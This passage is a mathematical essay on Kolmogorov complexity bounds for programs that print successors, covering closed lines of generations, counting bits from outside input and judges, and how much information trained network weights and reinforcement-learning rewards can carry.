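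A program can also find an item by testing all the candidates. Yudkowsky imagines one that defines an artificial biology with its own genes and simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. The organisms compete, and after a number of generations fixed in advance, the program prints the one with the highest score. If p is the code that specifies the tournament and the scoring, and q is the winner, then K(q) ≤ |p|, because running p prints q. This bound holds even though we would expect the organisms to become more and more intricate.

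The losing organisms cannot be much more complex either. If we number all 10^44 organisms in order of birth, each number has at most 147 binary digits and takes at most 295 bits in the self-delimiting code. If the tournament program has a complexity of a million bits, every organism in it therefore has a complexity of at most 1,001,295 bits.

This depends on the tournament being closed. The number of generations has to be part of the code, and any mutations have to come from a pseudorandom generator inside the program. Yudkowsky notes that if someone made a few million random changes from outside the program, the complexity would rise sharply, because a description of the result would have to include them. Changes chosen by a simple criterion would add much less, since the description could include the criterion instead.

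### What p can still do

As with the code optimizer, the output can be far longer than p, for example if p expands its loops into millions of separate instructions.

The inequality also allows q to be a compressed version of p, even a shortest program for the text of p, since the complexity of such a program exceeds K(p) by at most a constant. No general method can find such a program, but p could find one if it had the number K(p) built in.

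Corrections often make a program simpler. A commenter under *Contra Anton* describes a program that predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred data points. A better program uses a parabola, specified by the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. A closed program that already contains the data and a general method for fitting curves could make this change by itself. The inequality allows any correction that follows from what p already contains, however hard it is to work out.

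A faster program doesn't have to be more complex either. Hutter proved that every program has an equivalent version that is longer than the shortest provably equivalent program by at most a constant. Apart from a start-up time, this version takes at most five times as long as any program for which both the equivalence and a quickly computable time limit can be proved. The start-up time is enormous because the version looks for such programs by searching through all proofs while it runs.

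### Offspring that can do more than their parents

The inequality sets an upper limit on the complexity of the offspring, but offspring can be exactly as complex as their parent, as when a program prints itself. The inequality therefore doesn't support the claim, which people sometimes make, that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. *Theoretical Background* calls this claim "necessary degeneracy" and gives the usual example, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line.

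John von Neumann thought that degeneracy affected only small machines. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed, he wrote that machines below a critical size produce simpler machines, while those above it can produce machines more complex than themselves, which in turn produce still more complex ones. He called this process "explosive". His claim that a machine can produce a more complex one seems to contradict the inequality.

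But von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", not the length of a description, as the passages quoted by Zhang and colleagues show. He meant how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, and explicitly not how involved the machine itself is. He never gave a precise definition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine could measure the critical size. The threshold would then be a number of bits, but the offspring of a closed system could still exceed their parent's Kolmogorov complexity by only a constant.

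In von Neumann's design, too, a simple constructor can build a more complex machine. The constructor is universal, meaning that it can build any machine described on its tape. If it has a complexity of 50,000 bits and the tape describes a machine with a complexity of 950,000 bits, the offspring is 19 times as complex as the constructor. The parent, however, includes the tape as well as the constructor, and their combined complexity is at least 950,000 bits minus a constant.

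*From Idea to Reality* says that von Neumann showed how machines could have offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. *Theoretical Background* says that he barely addressed whether a line of machines can keep getting better. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about a single generation. A tape describing a more capable machine is enough for one improvement, but a line that keeps improving needs a method for writing better and better tapes.

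In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), John Myhill showed that a theorem-proving machine can produce offspring that can prove more theorems than it can, and that this can continue from generation to generation.

We can construct such a line using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal theory containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Let the machine M₀ contain a list of true axioms for arithmetic. It first prints its successor M₁, then starts deriving theorems. M₁ has the same program and axioms, plus a new axiom stating that the axioms of M₀ are consistent. The new axiom is true because true axioms can't lead to a contradiction, but M₀ can't prove it. So M₁ proves everything M₀ proves and at least one more theorem. Each machine builds its successor in the same way, so the line never ends.

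Each step uses the same short routine, which reads the current axioms and adds the statement that they are consistent. K(M₁) is therefore at most K(M₀) plus a constant. If K(M₀) is a million bits and the constant is 1,000 bits, the millionth descendant has a complexity of at most 1,001,041 bits, since its position in the line takes 41 bits to specify. Its list of axioms is very long but almost entirely predictable.

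So the machines become strictly better at proving theorems while their complexity barely changes. But Chaitin's limit on provable lower bounds hardly rises, because it depends on the complexity of the theory, and even the millionth descendant is at most 1,041 bits more complex than M₀.

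## Counting generations

A successor can print a successor of its own, and so on. Let p₀ be the starting program p, let pₜ be the program in generation t, and suppose that every program in the line is closed. Each step can raise the complexity by at most the additive constant, so after t steps

K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + t × constant

This bound is correct but far too loose. If K(p₀) is 1,000,000 bits and the constant is 1,000 bits, it allows the millionth generation a complexity of 1,001,000,000 bits, about a thousand times that of the starting program.

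### One number instead of a million constants

The one-step proof puts a fixed procedure in front of a program for p₀, with the meaning "run the program that this prints". Applying the proof a million times puts a million copies of the same procedure there. A loop needs only one copy and the number of repetitions. So we join a fixed routine, a shortest program for p₀ and a shortest program for the number t. The routine makes U do the following:

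1. Run the first program and store p₀.
2. Run the second program and store t.
3. Run the stored program p₀ and replace it with its output, and do this t times in all, each time with the latest program.
4. Print the program that is now in store.

The length of this joined program gives the bound

K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(t) + constant

This holds even if every generation changes how it writes the next one, because the new method is part of the program's text, and the routine just runs that text.

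We can bound K(t) more tightly with a shorter code than the one that takes 41 bits for a million. The Elias delta code gives the number of binary digits, then the digits after the leading 1, which every positive number has. One million has 20 binary digits, and 20 is 10100 in binary. Its code is four zeros, which indicate that five digits follow, then 10100, then the remaining 19 digits, for a total of 28 bits. The millionth generation therefore has a complexity of at most 1,000,000 + 28 + 1,000 = 1,001,028 bits, if the constant also covers the decoder.

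| Generation number near | Bits from adding 1,000 per step | Bits for the number in the delta code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 28 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10^12 | 38 |
| 10^20 | 10^23 | 79 |

The code can't be improved much for most numbers. Numbers near 10^20 have 67 binary digits. There are 2^66 numbers of that length, and at most 2^56 of them, about one in a thousand, have a complexity of 56 bits or less. But a program can compute 10^20 itself from a fixed routine for powers of ten and the exponent 20, which takes 9 bits in the delta code.

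If we already have p₀, we only need the number:

K(pₜ|p₀) ≤ K(t) + constant

Anyone with the starting program and enough computing time can thus reconstruct the millionth generation from a 1,028-bit message, however much its text has changed.

Physicists use the same argument for systems that follow a fixed rule. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) points out that the complexity of such a system changes extremely slowly, because the initial state, the rule and the number of repetitions determine every later state. According to *Causality* (2016), the complexity in a deterministic Turing machine grows at most logarithmically with time, and this limit could serve as a criterion for determinism. If the complexity of a line of programs rose by 10,000 bits in a million generations, the line could not be closed. But this criterion is hard to apply, because we usually can't prove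 that a particular program has high complexity.

### A machine that numbers its copies

The term K(t) is small, but the bound is false without it. Matt Mahoney's opening post in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 mailing-list thread on recursive self-improvement, included the claim that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc refuted it in a short post, which McCabe (2008) quotes in full.

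De Blanc's machine contains a model number and prints a copy of itself with that number raised by one. We can write such a program with Kleene's recursion theorem. Machine 1 prints machine 2, machine 2 prints machine 3, and no two machines in the line are the same.

Suppose machine 1 has a complexity of a million bits. Only finitely many programs have a complexity of a million bits or less, and the line contains infinitely many different programs, so some are more complex than that. Let machine N be the first of these. Machine N − 1 then has a complexity of at most a million bits, so it prints a successor more complex than itself.

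We can't tell from the argument which machine this is. There are at most 2^1,000,000 programs with a complexity of a million bits or less, so N is at most 2^1,000,000 + 1, but the chain rule gives a much lower limit. Each machine consists of a fixed body and a model number, and most numbers with 4,000 binary digits add nearly 4,000 bits to the complexity of the body. The comparison with machine 1 uses three constants of 1,000 bits each, so most machines with a 4,000-digit model number are more complex than machine 1. The first increase may come much earlier, perhaps even in the first copy.

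The non-increase inequality still holds, because the complexity of machine N can exceed that of machine N − 1 by at most the additive constant. A program can therefore print a more complex program, but the increase can't be larger than that constant. McCabe accepted the counterexample and replied with the correct theorem, which includes the constant.

De Blanc's counting argument works for any complexity threshold, not only the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many programs lie below a given threshold, so a line of successors that never repeats a program eventually exceeds it. Therefore, no fixed number of bits could replace K(t) in the bound.

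The extra bits in de Blanc's machine are of little use to it. They record how many machines came before it, and apart from this number, the millionth machine is identical to the first.

### The complexity of a program and of its generation number

In de Blanc's machine we can read the generation number directly from the text. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved that a similar relation holds for every computable system that never repeats a state, even if no part of the state looks like a counter. Let Mₜ be the state at time t. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the system and its initial state but not on t, such that

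|K(Mₜ) − K(t)| ≤ c

The first half of the proof is the bound we already have, since the initial state, the rule and t are enough to compute Mₜ. For the second half, we compute t from the initial state, the rule and Mₜ by running the system from the start and counting the steps until Mₜ appears. No state occurs twice, so the count is t. K(t) can therefore exceed K(Mₜ) by at most the complexity of the initial state and the rule, plus a constant.

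In our example, the states are the programs pₜ and the rule is U. The constant c is K(p₀) + 1,000 = 1,001,000 bits, which makes the theorem weak for early generations. For t near one million, the upper bound on K(pₜ) is 1,001,028 bits and the lower bound is negative. The lower bound is informative only if t has more than a million binary digits.

We get a sharper result if p₀ is available on a separate tape. By the same two-part proof, K(pₜ|p₀) and K(t|p₀) differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every generation and no longer includes K(p₀). The information in pₜ that is missing from p₀ is therefore the information in the number t, to within 1,000 bits.

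In the line of theorem provers built with Gödel's theorem, for example, each machine proves more than its parent. But anyone who has the first machine can work out the millionth from its generation number, and the generation number from the machine.

### Why complexity rises and falls

K(t) doesn't increase steadily with t, because round numbers are much simpler than most of their neighbours. Near 10^20 the difference in K is about 70 bits, which is too small to matter when the constant is 1,000. For large enough numbers, the difference clearly exceeds the constant.

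Most generation numbers with about ten million binary digits have a complexity of roughly ten million bits, so by the theorem, most programs in these generations have a complexity of about nine million bits or more. But the number 2^10,000,000 is easy to describe. Its exponent takes 32 bits in the delta code, so the program in that generation has a complexity of at most 1,001,032 bits, if the constant covers a routine for powers of two. The complexity falls by about eight million bits between a typical generation and this one.

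The program's complexity can't fall all at once. A generation number j steps from 2^10,000,000 can be at most about K(j) bits more complex than 2^10,000,000 itself, plus a constant. Within a million generations on either side, that is less than 30 bits plus the constant, so the program stays simple throughout that range.

A line without repetitions eventually rises above any given level of complexity and stays there, since only finitely many programs lie below that level. Let B(n) be the largest number with a complexity of at most n bits. After generation B(n), every generation number has a complexity above n, so every program has a complexity above n − 1,001,000 bits. But B(n) grows faster than any computable function, as *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) explains. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe the same fact using the lowest complexity that occurs from a given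 point onwards, which tends to infinity, but more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

This matters for attempts to define open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new and sometimes more complex organisms. One definition by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues requires only that a system always exceed its current complexity at some later time. They point out that a program printing all strings in order would qualify, and so would de Blanc's machine. They therefore propose a stronger definition that also limits how far the complexity may drop. No computable system can satisfy it if we measure complexity by K, because K drops too far at round numbers. They apply the stronger definition to other measures, which give random strings a low value.

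### Machines with finite memory

A real computer can't produce infinitely many different programs. If its memory has w bits, it has 2^w possible states, so an isolated deterministic machine must return to an earlier state within 2^w steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) applies this limit to cellular automata made of a row of w cells, each 0 or 1. An isolated row of ten cells, for example, has 1,024 states, so it must repeat one within 1,024 steps. Under the paper's definition, a row's evolution is unbounded only if it continues for more than 2^w steps without repeating, which requires influence from outside.

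Once a machine is in a cycle, a larger generation number no longer indicates a more complex state. The upper bound remains valid, but we can replace t with the first time the state appeared. The theorem that ties K(Mₜ) to K(t) holds only for these first appearances.

The size of the memory also limits the complexity. Gács's lecture notes give an upper bound of n + 2 log n plus a constant on the complexity of an n-bit string. With our constant, this is about 10,001,047 bits for a memory of ten million bits. If the machine starts with p₀ and an otherwise empty memory, the bound from the generation number stays below this limit until the generation number has about nine million binary digits. No computer will ever run for that many generations, so in practice time limits the complexity before memory does.

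*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) proves that the entropy of an isolated system, defined using K, almost never decreases by more than the complexity of the elapsed time plus a small allowance for chance. The bound needs the time term because a deterministic process with a very long cycle periodically returns to its simple starting state. For systems that start in a simple state, *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) cites a result by the physicist Wojciech Zurek that entropy grows logarithmically until the time approaches the length of such a cycle.

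### Smaller time steps

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues consider time the main source of complexity in a computable system, and they discuss the objection that K(t) grows only like the logarithm of t. They reply that the growth rate depends on the length of a time step. One second in the modelled system might correspond to an exponential number of steps in the computer that models it. The logarithm of an exponentially growing number of steps can grow as fast as time in the modelled system, or faster.

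We can test this with a computer that doubles its speed every second and so completes 2^s steps in s seconds. The number of a typical step in the last second has s binary digits and a complexity of about s bits. After a million seconds, or less than twelve days, K(t) would reach a million bits and could double the complexity of p₀.

But the state at the end of each second is still simple. After a million seconds the number of steps is 2^1,000,000, but someone who has p₀ can find that state with only a fixed routine and the number of seconds, which takes 28 bits. The complexity becomes large within a second and falls back by its end. The paper acknowledges that the reply loses its force when the conversion between seconds and steps is computable, as it is here. It also proves that counting the computer's steps instead of the system's own time units changes the complexity of the time by at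 most a constant.

The other problem is physical. The Planck time, the natural unit of time in fundamental physics, is about 10^−43 seconds, far shorter than any computer's clock cycle. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* puts the age of the universe at less than 2^203 of these units, so any whole number of them up to the present has a complexity of less than 219 bits plus a constant. Even if p₀ had started at the Big Bang and printed a new generation in every Planck time, the generation number would add less than a quarter of our additive constant. Squaring the number of generations would raise this to about 424 bits. The logarithm matters in the mathematics of infinite lines, but not for a machine we could build, however short its time steps.

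### Stopping at the first success

Instead of specifying a generation number, we can specify a test and take the first generation that passes it. Let D be a computable test that accepts or rejects any program after a finite time. A fixed routine can run the line from p₀, apply D to each generation, and print the first program that D accepts. So

K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(D) + constant

and the number t doesn't appear on the right. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use the same construction to limit the complexity of the first time at which a system has adapted to its environment.

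If the test has a complexity of 5,000 bits, the first program that passes has a complexity of at most 1,006,000 bits. This bound is the same whether that program appears in generation 12 or in a generation whose number has billions of digits. If p₀ already contains the test and applies it to its descendants, the test adds only a constant to the bound.

Both bounds are valid, so we can use whichever is lower. For any line that a computer could actually run, the bound from the generation number is nearly always lower. Suppose a test suite has a complexity of five million bits, and the first program that passes it is in generation 700,000. The bound from the test allows about six million bits, but the bound from the generation number allows only 1,001,028, because the test suite only singles out one number below a million. Someone who picks a favourite from the same generations by hand also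 adds at most 28 bits and a constant.

Reversing the argument gives a lower bound on the complexity of a test. If t is the first generation that D accepts, then t can be computed from p₀ and D, so K(D) is at least K(t|p₀) minus a constant. A short test therefore can't single out a generation whose number is complex relative to p₀. One can "cheat", in the paper's word, by writing the number into the test.

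The test has to reject unsuitable programs as well as accept suitable ones. Suppose we want the first program in the line that answers a certain question, and some of the programs run forever without answering. Running them all in parallel will find one that answers, if there is one, but a program earlier in the line might still answer if we kept running it. We can therefore compute the first success we observe from p₀ and the question, but we may not be able to compute the earliest successful generation.

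### The last generation

If a process halts, a routine of fixed length can run it from p₀ to the end and keep the last program. The last generation is therefore at most a constant more complex than p₀, however many generations there were. Because the halting problem is undecidable, we may not know in advance whether the routine will return an answer, but the routine doesn't need to include that information.

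One lemma by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues appears to conflict with this. It states that the first time a system has adapted can be more complex than the system and its environment by any computable margin. The proof uses a system that adapts when a certain machine halts. But by the paper's own inequality, the halting time is at most a constant more complex than the machine. The proof searches only through times with few digits, but a simple number can have many digits. It does show that no computable function bounds how long we may have to wait.

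If the last program runs forever without printing a successor, no general test can rule out that it will print one later.

We can turn the search that approximates K(x) from above into such a line, since there is no general way to tell when it has found a shortest program for x. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, adds that for any fixed number of steps and any margin we choose, the best program found is too long by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

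Let x be the text of p, which is eight million bits long and has a complexity of one million bits. Suppose each generation prints a successor whenever it finds a shorter program for x. The last generation then contains a shortest program for x. Each improvement saves at least one bit, so there can be only about seven million generations, and the number of the last one takes at most 31 bits. That number therefore adds almost nothing to the complexity, even though no test can find the last generation.

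To get a long sequence of generations, let p₀ run all self-delimiting programs of up to a million bits in parallel. Whenever one of them halts, the current generation adds it to a list and prints a successor that contains the new list. This p₀ is short because it consists of a simple search and the number 1,000,000. We will assume its complexity is 5,000 bits.

At most 2^1,000,000 of these programs halt, so the line has a last generation, whose list is complete. A fixed routine can use this list to run all the halting programs and print the first string that none of them prints. No program of up to a million bits prints that string, so its complexity is more than a million bits. The last generation therefore has a complexity of more than 999,000 bits, nearly 200 times that of p₀, although the line receives no input.

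The bound allows this because the number of the last generation can have a complexity of about a million bits. Early generations are limited to far less, and even generation 10^20 has a complexity of at most 5,000 + 79 + 1,000 = 6,079 bits. Waiting longer doesn't help in practice, because the last generation appears only when the slowest of the halting programs has finished. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) defines the busy beaver function BB(n) as the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits. Up to a constant change in n, BB(n) is the same as B(n), so it also grows faster than any computable function.

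Anyone who knew the number of the last generation could run the line up to that point and learn which programs of up to a million bits halt. But the number would have to come from outside the line. The program p₀ can't compute it and stop at that generation, because the program it printed would then be at most a constant more complex than p₀.

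## Counting outside input and choices

A program that reads a file, asks a person a question or waits for a test result isn't closed, and its successor can be more complex than the bounds so far allow. Let y be everything that p reads while it runs, and let q be the successor it prints. We can describe q with a fixed routine, a shortest program for p, and a shortest program that prints y when given p. The routine recovers p, uses it to recover y, runs p on y and prints the result. So

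K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(y|p) + constant

The input term K(y|p) counts only the information in the input y that can't be computed from p, however long the computation takes. Suppose p downloads a file of four million bits. If the file contains the first million digits of pi, it adds at most 28 bits for the number of digits, plus a constant for the routine that computes them. If it contains four million coin flips made after p was finished, it almost certainly adds about four million bits. If p sends a calculation to a faster computer and reads back the result, the input term is only a constant, because p already determines the request. This holds even if p would never have time to finish the calculation itself.

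With the right input, a very simple program can print an output of any complexity. Tromp's universal machine is an interpreter 232 bits long. If it reads a shortest program for a string x with a complexity of ten million bits, it prints x, which is more than 40,000 times as complex as the interpreter. The inequality still holds because the input term accounts for nearly all of the ten million bits.

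### What each channel can carry

Input can enter through several channels, and we can count the bits for each. The examples in the table assume that the text of p is a million characters of eight bits each.

| Channel | Example | Bits added, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A file that compresses to 300,000 bits for a machine that has p | 300,000 |
| Human edit | Someone types 500 characters into the text of p | 3,320 |
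| Human edit | Someone deletes one passage from p | 40 |
| Test result | Pass or fail | 1 |
| Test result | A score stored as a 32-bit number | 32 |
| Choice | One of 16 candidates | 4 |
| Moment of stopping | Someone stops the line at a generation near one million | 28 |

For the typed edit, the position in the text takes 20 bits, and the number of characters, 500, takes 15 bits in the delta code. Each character is one of 95 printable ones and takes about 6.57 bits, so all 500 take 3,285 bits. A deletion can be specified by just two positions, even if it removes half the program.

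A choice among N candidates carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Several answers in a row need no separators, because the fixed routine runs p until p requests an answer, reads that answer from the next bits of the description, and continues. In the example with p, 1,000 human choices among 16 candidates therefore add at most 4,000 bits, and K(q) is at most 1,005,000. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the candidates. If each one is a complete program of eight million bits, the person looks through 128 billion bits in total and still adds at most 4,000.

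The choices can add nearly that much. Suppose the 16 candidates differ only in a number from 0 to 15 that p stores permanently, and the person picks each time by flipping four coins. The successor then contains the results of 4,000 coin flips.

Predictable answers add less information. If a person approves 990 of 1,000 proposed changes and rejects ten, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to place the rejections. Specifying the actual placement takes 78 bits, and specifying the number ten takes eight more, so the 1,000 answers add at most 86 bits plus a constant.

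These counts assume that p can use only the answer. If p also records the millisecond at which the answer arrives, a single "yes" within a day can carry another 27 bits. A question that the person may leave unanswered has three possible outcomes instead of two.

For a line of successors, let y be the record of everything the whole line reads. The routine needs this record and the generation number only once, so K(pₜ) is at most K(p₀) + K(y|p₀) + K(t) plus a single constant.

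### When a program makes the choices

Counting four bits for every choice is wasteful if the choices follow a rule. Suppose a closed program J with a complexity of 10,000 bits compares the candidates and picks one each time. A fixed routine can then run p and J together, passing candidates one way and choices the other. It needs only p, J and the number of rounds t:

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(J) + K(t) + constant

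After a million choices, the input can add up to 4,000,000 bits by the direct count. The bound from J limits the complexity of q to at most 1,000,000 + 10,000 + 28 + 1,000 = 1,011,028 bits. The direct count is lower only when there are fewer than about 2,500 choices.

This applies to compilers, proof checkers and test suites. They are outside p and can give it many results it couldn't have computed in a reasonable time. But their answers contain no more information than the checker J and the questions. If p already contains a copy of J, or if J is a second copy of p, the answers add only a constant plus the information needed to specify the number of rounds.

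The judge has to be closed too. If J measures a program's speed on real hardware or consults users, we have to count the measurements and replies as further input. A large judge can also make the bound useless. A neural network with eight billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits, so counting four bits per choice gives a tighter bound until the network has made 32 billion choices.

For a human judge, we can usually use only the direct count, since nobody can write down a program that makes the same choices. The exception is a person who follows an explicit rule, such as "take the shortest candidate that passes the tests", and so adds only the information in the rule and the tests, however many candidates there are.

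In an email quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Matt Mahoney counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it uses no external information that was unavailable at the start, knows its goal and can test its own progress. This excludes machine learning, education and evolution. Under his definition the judge is part of the starting program, so the input term is zero. But some of his positive examples, such as books on how to write books, satisfy the definition only if the starting system also includes the people who write the books. The inequality doesn't require a sharp line between self-improvement and learning, because it can give the number of bits that came from outside.

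### The weights of a trained network

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. If we repeat the training with the same code, data, random bits and number of steps, on hardware that rounds in the same way, we get the same weights. So

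K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data|code) + random bits + K(number of steps) + constant

Suppose p is the training code, the data compress to 100 million bits, and training uses 256 random bits and a million steps. The weights then have a complexity of at most 101,001,284 bits. If the network has a billion 16-bit parameters, the file of weights is 16 billion bits long, about 160 times the bound. With ten billion parameters, the file would be ten times as long, but the bound would rise by only the six bits needed to specify the larger number. A network that learns a game only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, has no data to count beyond the rules.

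For large language models, the file of weights often gives a smaller bound than the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with eight billion parameters whose weights take up about 32 gigabytes (256 billion bits) and whose training text takes up about seven terabytes (56 trillion bits). The text would have to compress to less than half a percent of its size to give the smaller bound.

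Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the replay argument as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the training code, the initial weights and a set of inputs, such as images, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels in blocks, encoding each block using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. Bob decodes each block, then trains his own copy of the network in the same way so that he can decode the next. Alice sends only the encoded labels, but Bob ends up with both the labels and the exact weights.

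This method, prequential coding, also works for text, which a language model processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). A token takes three bits to encode if the current model gives it a probability of one in eight. The combined length of the message and the training code is an upper bound on K(weights). But the message has to reproduce every token exactly, including those from which the network learned nothing. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues tried the method on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens of text or image data. The message was longer than a file of the weights at 32 bits each, so it gave no useful bound.

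A common shortcut for estimating the information in the network alone is to subtract the number of bits that the finished network would need to encode the same data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut for rough estimates in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and explain why it doesn't bound K(weights). Each of the two lengths is an upper bound on a complexity, so their difference can be smaller than K(weights). Yang and colleagues prove that if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference does bound a description length averaged over the possible labels for the same inputs. This result is about a training procedure, and the complexity of one particular network could be higher.

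Requential coding avoids the subtraction by turning training into a series of choices among candidates. At each step, a student network generates candidate training samples using a pseudorandom generator with a known seed. A teacher network, usually trained on real data, accepts one of them, and the student trains on it. The description of the student records only the index of each accepted candidate, so a reader can rebuild the student without seeing the teacher or the real data.

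If the teacher considers a sample 1,000 times as likely as the student does, the student has to generate roughly 1,000 candidates before a suitable one appears, and its number takes about ten bits. On average this costs D bits per step, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student, a measure of how much their predictions differ. Qiu and colleagues write the candidate's number in the same delta code that we used for generation numbers, and prove that the expected length of a step is at most

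D + 2 log₂(1 + D) + 5.21

For the 100-million-parameter networks, the total was below 400 million bits, the size of a file that stores four bits per weight. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the total was about one bit per parameter. Among networks that predicted equally well, larger ones had shorter descriptions.

These figures come close to being true upper bounds on K(weights), with two qualifications. First, they apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher. Second, Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of the descriptions without writing them out, because the number of attempts needed to find the right candidates grows exponentially with D. But K doesn't depend on how hard a description is to find, and the researchers prove that the actual length is unlikely to be much greater than the calculated one.

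### How many bits a parameter stores

To show that weights contain a lot of information, we need a lower bound. By the chain rule, a dataset x is at most as complex as the weights plus whatever is missing from them, so

K(weights) ≥ K(x) − K(x|weights) − constant

If x is random, K(x) is close to its length. We can use the network's predictions to compress x, and the compressed length gives an upper bound on K(x|weights). The number of bits saved is then a lower bound on K(weights), up to a constant that includes the decoder.

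Morris and colleagues measured this saving. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits in weights that took up 110 million bits.

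*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same test to adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a network whose original weights stay fixed. Adapters stored less per parameter than the full network. At nearly the same size, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The measured amounts were 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

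The task also affects the figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used made-up facts instead of random tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used 96 training runs to measure how many random labels small networks could memorize, and got a much lower figure.

| Work | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
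| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, adapters only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up facts | about 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

These figures show the minimum a network can store, not an upper limit on K per parameter, because training may fail to find weights that store more. Doubling each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the stored amount by less than a tenth, but the extra bits could still contain information unrelated to the dataset.

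The figures aren't strict lower bounds on K for the tested networks either. Morris and colleagues drew their datasets from random seeds. If an ordinary pseudorandom generator turned the seeds into tokens, a short program can print the whole dataset x, so K(x) is tiny. The network that stored 25.1 million bits could then have a complexity no higher than the combined length of its training code, seed and number of steps, perhaps a million bits. The lower bound would hold for a network that memorized the same number of real coin flips. For the tested networks, 3.6 bits per parameter measures how much they store for someone who can't recompute the data.

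### How many bits a reward provides

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a reward, and changes its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. One answer and its reward make up an episode. If the reward is just "right" or "wrong", it carries at most one bit, however long the answer is.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses this limit to explain why small adapters are enough for such training. In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for that model had three million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the full network. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits.

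These numbers are upper bounds on how much the rewards add to the complexity of the tuned model given the original one. A complete bound also includes the training code, the problem texts, and any random bits used to sample answers. But the rewards may contribute much less than these bounds, because a program usually computes them from an answer key. If the 10,000 answers take 20 bits each and the checker takes 10,000 bits, the rewards add at most 210,000 bits. Repeating the problems a hundred times would raise the number of rewards to 32 million without raising this limit.

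Rewards are also a slow way to acquire information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares them with training on text, where each token provides up to 16 bits at the start of training and about three bits later. A reasoning model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit of reward, and for long tasks it may generate a million. According to the essay, a reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time, and all these bit counts are upper limits on what the model actually learns.

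Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give an example far below the ceiling. They trained a model with about seven billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 rewards. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, although training could change only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which a fixed procedure turned into changes throughout the network. Given the original model, the tuned one therefore has complexity at most 208 bits plus a constant. The constant covers the fixed procedure and is probably much larger than 208 bits, but it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

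Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions gave an accuracy of only 83%. The paper attributes this to the many details in a written solution that don't matter for getting the right answer, which the model can't distinguish from those that do. K likewise counts useless bits the same as useful ones.

Tan and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning by planting random numbers in the training data of a small language model, which could learn them only from the training answers. Imitation stored 92% of the bits of two-digit numbers and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none. The model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, and ruling out one of tens of millions of possibilities provides almost no information.

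The same comparison gave a different result on three-digit addition. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy, but reinforcement learning stored roughly 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for imitation. These estimates are based on how much better the model compressed its training answers than similar answers it hadn't seen, and they don't bound K. The model could already solve most of the problems, so it often produced the right answer and was rewarded. The one-bit reward was enough to single out a complete answer because the model had supplied the rest of the information itself.

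## Counting random bits

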